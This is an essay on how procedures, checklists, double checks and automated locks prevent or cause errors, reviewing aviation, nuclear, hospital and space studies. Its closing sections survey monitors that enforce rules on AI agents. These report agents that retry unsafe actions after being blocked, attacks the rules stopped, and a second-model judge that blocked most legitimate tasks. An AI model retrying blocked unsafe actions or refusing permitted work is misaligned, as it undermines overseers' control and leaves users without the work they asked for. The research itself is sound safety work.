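So far, the supervisor's task has been to notice when the executor departs from the procedure, but it is sometimes better to depart from it deliberately. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker contrasted two models of procedures in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003). In the first, a procedure is the best available way to do a job, and safety comes from following it. In the second, a procedure is one resource among others, and safety comes from people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. People may fail by following a procedure that does not fit the situation or by adapting it incorrectly.

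Suppose the data check at step 6 of the database change finds one damaged record among a million. The procedure requires the engineer to restore the old data, which undoes the night's work. Repairing the one customer's name by hand would take a minute and might be sensible, but the record might also be the first sign that the alteration has damaged thousands of others in a way the check cannot detect.

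In *Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations*, Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues (2019) tested whether strict compliance with a procedure makes people worse at handling unexpected situations. Forty students balanced supply and demand on a simulated power grid with wind, solar, a battery and a fuel cell. All had a basic manual that explained the equipment, and half also had a procedure for restoring the voltage and scheduling inspections. The experimenters told the students with the procedure to follow it strictly and warned them during training if they did not.

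The students then ran the grid for 15 simulated days. Nothing went wrong on six of them. On five, the students faced faults they had practised, and the procedure-followers tended to have fewer blackouts, but the difference was not significant. On the other four, the students faced new faults that the procedure could not solve, and the procedure-followers had significantly more blackouts and reported more time pressure. Takahashi and colleagues think the procedure-followers tried the procedure first and had too little time left when they gave up on it.

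The students without the procedure had spent their training working out their own responses, so they had more practice at what the new faults required. The experiment therefore does not show that having a procedure is harmful. The harm may come from training only in compliance, which better training could address. Takahashi and colleagues mention their earlier experiment, in which people coped better with unexpected situations when the procedure explained the reasons for its steps.

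*Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) reviews three studies of professional crews in the full-scale control room simulator at Norway's Halden reactor project. In the first, 14 Swedish crews had to deal with a leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into a steam generator. Radiation alarms normally reveal such a leak, and the procedure uses them to direct the crew to the right response. In the harder version, the alarms did not indicate the leak, so following the procedure literally would not lead a crew to that response. Nine of the 14 crews reached it anyway. In this and another hard scenario, the crews that made their own decisions mostly succeeded, while those that followed the procedure to the letter typically ran out of time.

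The scenario was based on a real event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in 1993, when the radiation monitors were twice not in alarm as the crew reached the step that depended on them. The crew had trained to follow the procedures strictly and did so at first. Then they realised what kind of leak they had, chose a different route through the procedures and brought the reactor to a safe state.

The second Halden study used five American crews, whose plants generally expect stricter compliance with procedures. In one scenario, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. The two crews that followed procedures most strictly spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling it with emergency injection, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. Those two crews also cooled it too far, which can endanger the reactor vessel. In another scenario, plant staff asked the control room to open some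 valves so that they could take a radiation reading. One crew waited for the procedure to call for this, forgot the request and never opened the valves, so it missed a chance to correct its diagnosis.

These comparisons favour departures from the text partly because the researchers chose scenarios in which literal compliance would cause trouble. Some crews may also have followed the text strictly because they were already struggling. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them.

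The third study gives a better idea of how far to trust operators' judgement. Six Swedish crews faced similar emergencies, and the researchers counted every intentional action that the current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions benefited the plant. How often a crew departed from the procedure was unrelated to its overall performance, but crews whose departures succeeded more often tended to perform better. The researchers attributed the bad decisions to gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

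A 60% success rate may be acceptable for actions that a crew can reverse, but it would be alarming for a step like altering the tables. A sensible rule for the database team would be to let an engineer depart from the procedure without consulting anyone when the result is easy to undo, such as making an extra backup, but to require a second informed opinion before any other departure.

A second opinion has to assess the situation as well as the text, because confirming that the crew is on the right step does not show whether the procedure still fits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plants added a shift technical advisor to each crew, partly to provide an independent view. Massaiu reports that in emergencies these advisors often help the crew follow the procedures instead of analysing the plant themselves.

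Automation makes this problem more pressing because a conventional program follows its steps more literally than any crew. A program running the Palo Verde procedure would have taken the wrong branch every time because the alarms were silent. The supervisor would then have needed the knowledge to recognise the leak and the authority to override a system that was working as designed. According to Massaiu, simulator training concentrates on carrying out procedures correctly in roughly the first hour of an emergency. The procedures are usually detailed enough for that hour, so operators get little practice at the later stages, where they most need their own judgement.

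### Few participants and frequent faults

Rare errors are hard to detect in studies with few participants. Suppose six pilots each supervise two automated checklists and none overlooks a wrong indication. Even if the twelve runs were independent, the true rate of oversights could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence limit. A study the size of Linskens and colleagues' can detect a large time saving, but it could not show that a design is safe even if it counted every error.

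Students are easier to recruit than reactor operators and may be adequate for comparing displays. Hall and colleagues cite research on their simulator in which results from students carried over well to licensed operators. However, students are a poor substitute for studying how experience changes supervision, as the dispute over awareness suggests. Sessions of a few hours are also too short to show whether participants, student or professional, would lose a skill through months of watching. The simulator studies can therefore test whether supervisors notice and understand a fault, but not how well they would restore a backup by hand after the system had done it for them for a year.

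The faults are also far more frequent than in most workplaces. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent twelve times in just over an hour, and Takahashi and colleagues' students met a new kind of fault on four days out of 15. People who have just seen the system fail have much more reason to watch it than an engineer whose automated procedure has worked two hundred times in a row, so these experiments may well understate how often a real supervisor would miss the first fault. However, other features of a simulator could raise the error rate, since students have little to lose from a simulated blackout.

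A team could reduce the problem by planting a single fault in months of otherwise ordinary practice runs. The database engineers might rehearse the change every few weeks on a copy of the shop's data, and in one rehearsal the system would report that an unreadable backup had passed its test. Only the first fault would give a fair result, because afterwards the engineers would be looking for another.

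## Field studies of checklists, double checks and automated checks

Researchers who watch people at their ordinary work see errors at their natural rate, which is rarely possible in a simulator. But they can't present everyone with the same fault, and no two flights or hospital wards are alike, so it is harder to work out how much a check contributed.

### Sixty airline flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines, which Berman, an airline pilot, observed from the cockpit's spare seat. He noted every deviation from the written procedures, however minor, and whether anyone corrected it. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight.

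| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures, such as setting up systems and navigating | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring, including required callouts | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The two pilots caught 129 of the deviations between them, or about 14%. The 18% figure also includes 17 that air traffic controllers caught and 11 that Berman pointed out himself.

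In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible consequence, while about 9% put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong speed. The pilots also had many opportunities to err. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under 1% of opportunities.

Conspicuous errors were much more likely to be corrected. Someone caught 14 of 18 errors in using the autopilot's control panel and 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. Like many omissions in the incident reports, an omitted verification leaves nothing to notice, but the crew loses a chance to catch a wrong setting.

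The most common deviation was a late or missing "1,000 feet to go" call before the aircraft reached its assigned altitude. Pilots missed this call about a third of the time, often because they waited for an automatic chime that sounds at the same point. The call is supposed to be an independent check on the automation. If someone has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who waits for it won't make the call.

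Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of the flying captain's. Berman couldn't tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots most often said they hadn't challenged an error because it seemed too minor, and next most often because they hadn't noticed it. A junior engineer who checks a senior colleague's database backup is in much the same position as the first officer. Even a technically independent check is of little use if the engineer is reluctant to report a problem.

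Pilots in their first year on an aircraft type made no more deviations than other pilots, although these airlines hired only experienced pilots. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. Pairing people who have worked together may therefore help, but it could also lead them to trust each other's work more.

These counts are rough because they depend on one observer, who was sometimes too busy taking notes to see everything. He also recorded more checklist and procedure deviations on the aircraft he knew best. An earlier set of cockpit audits found that crews caught 36% of errors, twice the rate in this study, possibly because the audit observers ignored trivial deviations. The differences between types of deviation are more reliable than the overall rate because they are large.

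### How pilots' checks failed

In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without properly verifying it. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a shorter article on the same flights, describes a captain who answered "Closed" to a question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that a cargo door was open. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said it was on when it was off.

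The first captain may have relied on memory, and a pilot doing that can confuse this flight with hundreds of earlier ones. The second probably saw what he expected to see, so telling him to look would not have helped. One pilot pointed at each item as he answered, which slows the check a little and draws both pilots' attention to the switch.

In another 48 cases, pilots merged two checks into one. At these airlines, a pilot first sets the controls from memory in a fixed order, called a flow, and then reads a checklist that confirms the most important settings. Some pilots skipped the flow and set the controls while reading the checklist. This removed the second check on those settings, and pilots could miss anything that was only in the flow. One airline's descent flow, for example, included a scan of the instruments for failure warnings that its checklist did not repeat.

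Crews had reasons other than laziness to merge the flow and the checklist. One checklist repeated almost the entire flow, so doing both must have seemed pointless, and crews are often short of time. Similarly, an engineer on the database team who had to inspect the backup as soon as it finished and again at the hold point would probably do only the second inspection on a busy night.

A third mechanism was habit. One airline flew a mixed fleet of Boeing 737s, a few of which required the first officer to switch the pressurisation system to flight mode after engine start. On a flight in one of these aircraft, the first officer omitted this step, perhaps from habit formed on the more common aircraft. Two later checklists covered that panel, but neither pilot noticed the wrong setting. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes call this kind of memory failure "habit capture", one of four themes they found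 in 75 incident reports.

This is only one flight and the explanation is a guess, but the case suggests that people find the old version of a procedure especially hard to forget when they still use it elsewhere. An engineer who looks after ten shops with one database each and an eleventh with two is constantly reminded of the old procedure, which backs up only one.

In 2005, a Helios Airways 737 took off with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed the setting when they set up the cockpit and again on two checklists. They lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died. The three checks were far from independent, because the same two people were looking at the same panel with the same expectations. Dismukes and Berman (2008) report in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit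 Operations* that 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 were mainly due to crew error. In five of them, the crew also failed to catch an error with the checklist, having forgotten a critical task.

### Replaying accidents with electronic checklists

Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, estimated how many past accidents a better checklist would have prevented. He worked for Boeing, which had introduced an electronic checklist on its 777. He and a Boeing colleague searched for accidents since late 1978 involving large jets with two-person crews, initially reviewed several hundred and analysed 81 in detail.

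For each accident, the analysts estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error and the probability that an electronic checklist would have prevented the accident if the crew had made the error. They set the first probability to 1 if the investigation had clearly documented an error, to between 0.40 and 0.75 if an error was probable, and to 0 if another explanation was equally plausible. They multiplied the two probabilities to get the accident's "save". For example, if an error was 60% likely and the checklist had an 80% chance of preventing the accident, the save was 0.48. They then added up the saves for each of three designs.

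| Design | Main errors it blocks | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone: marks the current item, keeps the crew's place and shows the next list | Skipped items, skipped lists, wrong branches, forgotten deferred items | 8.3 |
| Linked to aircraft sensors, as on the 777 | Also wrong switches, items wrongly confirmed as done, wrong emergency checklists | 15.2 |
| Linked to sensors, with a warning before take-off or landing | Also normal checklists that the crew never opens | 19.5 |

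The 1987 crash of an MD-80 in Detroit illustrates the method. The crew was distracted while taxiing, skipped the taxi checklist and went on to the take-off checklist. Only the taxi checklist included the flaps, and the crew did not set them. The aircraft's warning system also failed, and 156 people died. An electronic checklist would have displayed the taxi list first and shown the flaps as incomplete, so Boorman judged that it would very probably have prevented the crash.

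The totals are less reliable than their decimal places imply. One of the two analysts had designed electronic checklists and the other had trained pilots to use them, and Boorman acknowledges that they "were not unbiased". They also made their estimates together, so there are no separate ratings to compare.

The method counts as saves the accidents that an electronic checklist might have prevented, but it can't subtract any that the checklist might have caused, for instance because a crew trusted a faulty sensor. It also leaves out flights on which the paper checklist worked.

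The ranking of the three designs also reveals little, because each includes nearly everything in the one before and could hardly do worse. The size of the differences between them is more interesting. Linking the checklist to the aircraft added 6.9 saves, nearly as many as the stand-alone version achieved, which suggests that keeping one's place is only about half the problem. This comparison is partly hypothetical, however, because only the 777 design existed.

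Veillette (2012), in *Give E-Checklists an A+*, reports that a simulator study, cited by Boorman in another article, found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper. Veillette found that many pilots still preferred paper. Some wanted the screen space for maps and traffic. Others could not use the electronic version because it did not match the checklist the regulator had approved for their company. Operators also complained that electronic lists were hard to alter when the approved version changed. An electronic checklist with outdated steps could therefore prevent skipped items but cause changed-instruction errors.

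### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have relied on second-person checks for decades, particularly for children and high-risk drugs. Two nurses verify the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives the drug. There is surprisingly little research on whether this works.

Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, only three of high quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another found no link and the third reported only how often nurses double-checked.

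*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that this 29% reduction, less than one error per 1,000 medications, mattered clinically. It is also smaller than the 45% reduction that the dependence formula gives for a fairly good checker who relies heavily on a colleague.

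The likely reason is that the second nurse seldom works independently. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports direct observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. Where the rules required a double-check, nurses nearly always did one, but it was rarely independent. Very often the first nurse had "primed" the second by sharing the answer. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with single checks. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

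The same study found fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a second check that the rules did not require. A check may work better when a nurse chooses to do it because something seems wrong. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful or have more time, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

The same difficulty affects *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units. Compared with units that double-checked every drug during preparation, those that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors. Units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that double-checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how readily they reported errors.

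Nurses have understandable reasons for priming each other. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's wards, nurses cited a lack of people and time. Some also found the second check superfluous for familiar drugs. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". Such a dose usually is still right, which is why nurses keep priming each other. A primed check was also enough to get the two signatures the hospital required.

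Even when people check, they may check very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. The item checked most often was the dose, which 48% checked.

Some evidence supports double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of errors in public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But the audit compared errors only with one another, so it can't show whether double-checking made them less frequent. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agrees that good studies are scarce but still recommends judicious use of double checks.

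This position seems reasonable. The evidence is against the primed checks that hospitals usually do, and truly independent checks are so rare that hardly anyone has measured them. Reminders and training led nurses to double-check more often in the few evaluations that Zhao and colleagues found, but more checks of the same kind would mostly take more time. Hospitals would probably do better to require fewer double-checks and give the second nurse the prescription and the drug without the first nurse's answer.

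### Software in a pharmacy and an MRI scanner

A hospital can also automate part of the procedure. Smith, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of implementing the aseptic compounding management system, Medcura*, evaluated a program that a hospital in Southampton uses when preparing chemotherapy. A pharmacist enters the order, and Medcura calculates the dose and expiry time, prints the worksheet and labels, and lists the items to collect. Staff previously copied much of the information by hand.

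The rate of errors that staff caught before the medicines left the unit fell from 2.9% in the eight months before the program arrived to 2.1% in the 25 months after. Smith and colleagues say the fall was not statistically significant, and they did not formally test the program's effect. Labelling errors fell from 51% of the total to 15% (from roughly 40 a month to 8), while errors in assembling the equipment rose from 14% to 28.5% (from roughly 11 a month to 15).

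Part of the rise came from the program's rigidity. Staff could previously choose from a range of syringe sizes, but Medcura specified one, and picking another now counted as an error. These errors posed no risk to patients. Some staff also pointed out that the list of items to collect was incomplete. The remaining items were in instructions on a separate page, which people who thought they knew the method did not always read.

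The program moved one risk to an earlier step. If the pharmacist enters the wrong order, every label and calculation will match it, and staff worried that nobody would notice the mistake until the final check. The study could not have measured this problem well because it counted only errors that staff noticed and reported. A lower count could mean that staff made fewer errors or that they caught fewer. The first explanation is much more likely for labels, because the program eliminated copying, but it is less certain for the total.

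Medcura is only a partial test of enforced steps. It controlled what went on the worksheet and which equipment staff were supposed to use, but it had no scales or cameras to confirm what they did while mixing the drugs.

Glessgen, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Automated vs manual cardiac MRI planning*, studied software that carries out the procedure itself. To scan a heart, a technologist must find the right planes, set up each sequence of images and remember every view. At a Geneva hospital, AI-based software did this for 44 patients and technologists did it for 38, with the two methods alternating weekly. Radiologists checked each image as it appeared and had any faulty ones repeated.

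The automated scans had an average of 0.45 errors each, compared with 1.13 for the manual ones. Technologists omitted nine views, and the software omitted none. The software made 19 errors in choosing the planes and the technologists made 26, but this difference was not significant. Of the 44 automated scans, 13 needed at least one correction.

| Technologist's experience with heart scans | Errors per manual scan | Errors per automated scan |
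|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 1.33 (6 scans) | 0.25 (8 scans) |
| 2 to 5 years | 1.36 (11 scans) | 0.44 (18 scans) |
| Over 5 years | 0.95 (21 scans) | 0.56 (18 scans) |

The software seems to help less experienced staff most, but only the difference in the middle group was statistically significant. The apparent rise in errors with experience in the automated scans is probably due to chance, since the lowest figure is based on two errors in eight scans.

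The radiologists knew which scans were automated, and this could have influenced what they counted as an error. When two readers later graded the main planes without this information, the two methods scored about the same. Employees of Siemens, the scanner's manufacturer, co-wrote the study.

The study's main gap on supervision is that radiologists caught the errors, so it does not show whether a technologist with one year's experience would notice that the software had chosen the wrong plane. A small hospital might buy the software because it lacks experienced staff, and it would then depend on inexperienced technologists to notice such errors.

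### Last-minute notes on a space station

A check can also fail because someone changes the instructions just before use. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus* (Uhlig, Mannel and colleagues, 2015) examined 160 activities in Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. Astronauts there follow written procedures, which "execution notes" in their daily schedule can modify. In 43% of the activities, the note limited the crew to certain steps, and in 8% it corrected details of the procedure.

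The notes save the ground team from writing and approving a new procedure for each small variation. Uhlig and colleagues warn that astronauts become more likely to make mistakes as a note lists more steps to skip or perform. They counted notes and radio calls but did not measure error rates for activities with or without such notes.

The warning is still plausible. An astronaut has to keep the note in mind while reading a document that shows every step, including the ones to skip. The pharmacy had a similar problem with equipment listed in two places. Uhlig and colleagues describe a proposal to merge the note into the procedure, so the crew would see only the steps that apply. This should make it harder to perform a step by mistake, but if the ground team removes the wrong step, the crew will not see that it is missing.

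The study contains some evidence about hold points. In 15% of the procedures, the crew had to ask the ground for permission before certain steps, but in two-thirds of these cases the call only kept the ground team informed. In 6% of the activities, a call that the procedure or note required never took place. Uhlig and colleagues don't report whether the missed calls were requests for permission or routine status reports, or whether any harm followed. If crews often have to ask for permission when no decision depends on the call, every hold point could become a formality.

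### Four kinds of check

The checks in these studies differ in what they can detect. A memory aid, such as a paper checklist, lists the steps and shows people their place in the procedure. A second person can compare the work with the instructions and judge whether the instructions make sense. A sensor reports the state of the equipment, and a lock blocks the next step until a condition is met.

| Check | Errors it can stop | New errors it can bring | Evidence |
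|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | Skipped or repeated steps, lost place | Answering without looking, following an outdated list | Fair support from laboratory work and reliability tables, but few field comparisons |
| Second person | Almost any error the person can recognise, including an unsuitable procedure | Each person relies on the other, juniors stay silent | Most field research, with little benefit from primed checks and too few independent ones to judge |
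| Sensor confirmation | Wrong settings, steps falsely reported as done | People stop looking, or accept a faulty reading | Plausible, but the accident estimates come from a manufacturer |
| Lock | Going on without a required step or condition | Blocking a sensible action, or satisfying the lock without doing the work | Strong in one laboratory task, weak in the field |

These categories overlap. The Boeing 777's checklist, for example, is a memory aid with sensors. It won't display "checklist complete" until every item is done, but it doesn't stop the crew from taking off. If the database team had a similar display, an engineer in a hurry could ignore the missing tick and type the command to alter the tables, whereas a lock would block the command.

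How well a lock prevents errors depends on the condition it tests. The two-signature rule in the children's wards worked rather like a lock, and nurses satisfied it without an independent check. If the database program unlocks step 5 when an engineer ticks "backup tested", it has the same weakness. It would be much better for the program to load the backup itself, compare its record count with that of the live database, and unlock the step only if they match.

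The program still cannot detect some errors. A backup may have the right number of records but contain last week's prices, and counting records cannot reveal that tonight is a bad time for the change because a sale starts at midnight. A second person is most useful for catching these errors. Before reading the executor's report, the engineer at the hold point should open a few recent orders and ask whether the change should go ahead at all.

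The team also needs a way to override the lock, because the test may be broken or the procedure may not fit the situation. The laboratory redesign that prevented people from forgetting the last step worked in a game where that step was always correct. In a real shop, an override that requires a second engineer and a written reason would allow for exceptions. If the team starts using the override every week, it should repair the lock or revise the procedure before the override becomes another formality.

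## Checking a procedure and its execution by formal methods

A lock can enforce only the steps and conditions that somebody has written down, and those may be wrong. One US airline's procedure for unevenly extended wing flaps was inaccurate for about five years because the airline had specified a non-standard power supply for the flaps and never changed the procedure to match. Degani, Heymann and Shafto report this case in *Formal Aspects of Procedures* and note that airlines usually design procedures informally, with a manager and a few experienced pilots relying on knowledge and intuition. They propose adding a formal check by describing the machine and the procedure precisely enough to search for faults before anyone uses the procedure.

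### An irregular engine start

The analyst models the machine as a set of states, such as "idle" or "too hot". Events move the machine from one state to another, sometimes only if a condition holds. A procedure is a path through these states. The analyst marks where the path should end and which states it must avoid, then follows every action the operator might take. This search can show that a procedure is unsafe (it leads to a forbidden state), blocked (no permitted step leads onward) or ambiguous (more than one next step fits the text).

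Degani and colleagues applied this to the Boeing 757's procedure for an engine that overheats or otherwise fails to start normally. In simplified form, the pilot should:

1. Cut off the fuel.
2. Set the start selector to "ground", which engages the starter.
3. Turn the engine with the starter for 30 seconds or until the exhaust temperature is below 180 degrees, whichever is longer, unless there is no oil pressure.

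According to a note underneath, if the starter has already cut out, the pilot should reselect "ground" when the fan speed is below 20%. Pilots must perform the first two actions immediately and from memory.

In the model, the safe path leads from an overheated engine to one that is spinning without fuel, then to one that the starter is turning, and finally to idle. Several mistakes lead off this path:

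| What the pilot does | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or engages the starter with the fuel still on | Severe engine damage |
| Cuts off the fuel but never engages the starter | The engine does not cool as intended |
| Engages the starter without oil pressure | Severe engine damage |
| Engages the starter while the fan is above 20% | Starter damage |

Oil pressure and fan speed are therefore preconditions for engaging the starter, but the printed procedure mentions them only afterwards. A pilot who performs each line in turn could damage the engine before reaching the warning. The third step is also ambiguous, because "or" suggests that either condition is enough, while "whichever is longer" makes both necessary. A formal version must state the condition as "at least 30 seconds and below 180 degrees".

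This was a desk analysis, so it does not show how often pilots made these mistakes. The model also uses the same failure state for an engine that the pilot has ruined by turning it without oil and for one that the pilot rightly leaves alone because an oil line has burst. The two outcomes need separate states, because a search of the model could not show whether the pilot had made the right decision or the damaging one.

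### Searching the database change

For the eight-step database change, the team might start with three order constraints. In temporal logic notation, ¬ means "not", ∨ "or", → "if, then", U "until", G "always" and F "eventually".

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Writes stop before the backup | (¬backup U stop) ∨ G ¬backup |
| The backup passes its test before the tables change | (¬alter U tested) ∨ G ¬alter |
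| Alerts come back before the run ends | G (silence → F restore) |

The top formula means that either no backup takes place until writes have stopped, or none takes place at all. A checker can detect a violation as soon as the executor starts a backup too early. It can't declare the alerts constraint broken until the run ends, because the executor might still restore the alerts.

A small model needs only five yes-or-no facts: whether alerts are on, whether writes are on, whether the backup is complete, whether it has passed its test, and whether the tables have changed. These have 32 combinations. The executor can be at any of ten points (the eight steps, restoring the old data, and the end), so there are at most 320 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. The model leaves open whether a backup will load or a data check will pass, so the checker explores both outcomes of each.

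It would soon find this sequence: steps 1 to 5, a data check that finds damaged records, restoration of the old data, and the end of the run. The alerts are still off, which violates the third constraint, and the shop is still closed. The procedure gives no next step after the restoration. The author can fix this by sending the executor to step 7.

The checker would also find a loop. If the backup never loads, the executor keeps making and testing new ones while the shop stays closed. This breaks none of the constraints, but the run never ends. A limit of three attempts, followed by steps 7 and 8, would solve the problem.

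The team can then let the model skip any one step and see which omissions the constraints detect. They detect a skipped step 2, 4 or 8 but not the other five. Skipping step 7 leaves the shop closed, which customers would soon report. Skipping step 6 is worse, because the shop reopens with unchecked data. If the executor skips step 3, the test in step 4 might load last night's backup and pass, and the tables would then change without a current backup. The constraint on testing should therefore require that the tested backup was made during this run, after writes stopped.

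### Comparing a revision with the old version

A checker can also follow the old and new versions of a procedure side by side and list the states that only one of them can reach. The author then confirms that each difference is intended. Suppose the author revises step 3 to back up both of the shop's databases but leaves step 4 as it was. The one changed line looks correct when the texts are compared, but the list of states shows that the new version can reach step 5 with an untested backup, which the old version could not.

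For SOHO, the useful constraint would have been that no sequence may end with Gyro A stopped and its restart function off. Unlike the old version, the new version of A_CONFIG_N could break this constraint, so a search could have found the fault before the new version entered service. Somebody would still have had to write the constraint, which the manufacturer's engineer had stated only in emails.

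Recordings of old runs can also help test new rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for AI agents and checks the rules against such recordings before release. One policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The system turned this into a ban on requesting payment when a bill was overdue, which is the only time a request makes sense. The replay made the error obvious, because the ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

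Replay results are harder to interpret when the revision is meant to change what happens. A correct rule requiring two backups would reject every recorded run of the old one-database procedure. Replay can count the rejections, but someone who knows why the procedure changed has to decide whether they are errors.

### Blocking a step during a run

Even a sound procedure needs checking as it runs, because the executor may depart from it without visibly changing the result. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example of two agents that produce the same answer, although only one looked up the evidence the procedure required.

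A monitor placed between the executor and the equipment can check each proposed action in three stages:

1. It compares the action with the steps already taken and the order constraints.
2. It tests the action's preconditions against the current state of the system.
3. It lets the action through, or blocks it and returns a reason.

When the run is about to end, it also lists any remaining duties, such as restoring the alerts.

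The precondition must be checked at the same moment as the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested 16 operations on a real database system, including a change to its structure. In many trials, they deliberately made another change just before the operation took effect. Checking first and writing afterwards produced unsafe results in 45.5% of trials, exactly as often as not checking at all. Building the check into the write command prevented every unsafe result that the declared conditions covered, and took a median of 0.19 milliseconds. When the other change was not deliberately timed, separate checks failed in at most 0.2% of attempts. That may be tolerable for a step the team can repeat, but step 5 is irreversible, and a colleague could reopen writes just after the monitor checked.

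The monitor must also test the right condition. A simple safeguard blocks the action if anything in the relevant record has changed since the agent read it. In the same trials, this safeguard blocked the action after 80% of harmless changes, such as an added audit note. Testing only the facts that made the action safe never blocked it after a harmless change.

A good explanation makes a blocked agent less likely to retry. In a test with four small AI models, all retries were unsafe. When the system reported only that the record had changed and showed a possibly outdated copy, the models retried 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time.

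### Detection, false alarms and cost with AI agents

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) compared rule enforcement with two alternatives in seven simulated customer-service settings. Their system, ContrAgent, converts rules into small state machines that check each action. The same AI model acted as the agent throughout.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
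|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second AI model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model would have rated the same as ContrAgent on safety alone because it blocked as many forbidden tasks, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work.

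Xiao and colleagues also applied their rules to recorded runs of 23 AI models. The rules raised false alarms in fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, but they caught between 55% and 100% of unsafe runs, depending on the model. Most misses occurred because no rule covered the violation, so interpreting the agents' actions more accurately would have helped little.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, used a mathematical solver to check whether each proposed action still left some permitted way to continue. Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. Enforcement raised both figures to 100%, which is nearly guaranteed because the system refuses any action that breaks its rules. The agent also completed slightly more retail tasks with enforcement (80.5% compared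 with 76.5%), which is more informative. With a smaller open model, enforcement raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

Yu and colleagues scored their system with a separate set of handwritten rules, which is a fairer test. The share of an agent's changes that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. The agent's estimated chance of completing the same airline task three times out of three rose significantly, from 23% to 37%, while retail task completion did not change significantly. In a test on workplace messaging, one repair to the rules stopped every attack that had previously succeeded, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

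An AI model had drafted those rules from the written policies, and 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts could not have worked as written. In one, the instruction to authenticate customers before any action also blocked the two tools that authenticate customers, so no conversation could proceed. The system repaired this automatically, but it checks for such blockages one rule at a time, so it can miss a pair of rules that each require the other to be satisfied first.

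General-purpose rules produce many more false alarms. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules such as "an approval must come before any payment or deletion" on recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, these figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules in effect flagged every payment. A database team that wants to enforce its hold point therefore has to record who released it, for which run, and when.

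Checks on single commands also produce more false alarms as they catch more errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports checks that caught 95.8% of invalid computer commands before they ran but also rejected 10% of valid ones. Exact checks, such as whether the program exists, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. In a run of 60 valid commands, a 10% rate would mean about six needless stops, enough for a supervisor to learn to dismiss them. The exact checks could block commands automatically, while the less certain ones could just flag commands for a closer look.

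### APEX: software that watches a person's steps

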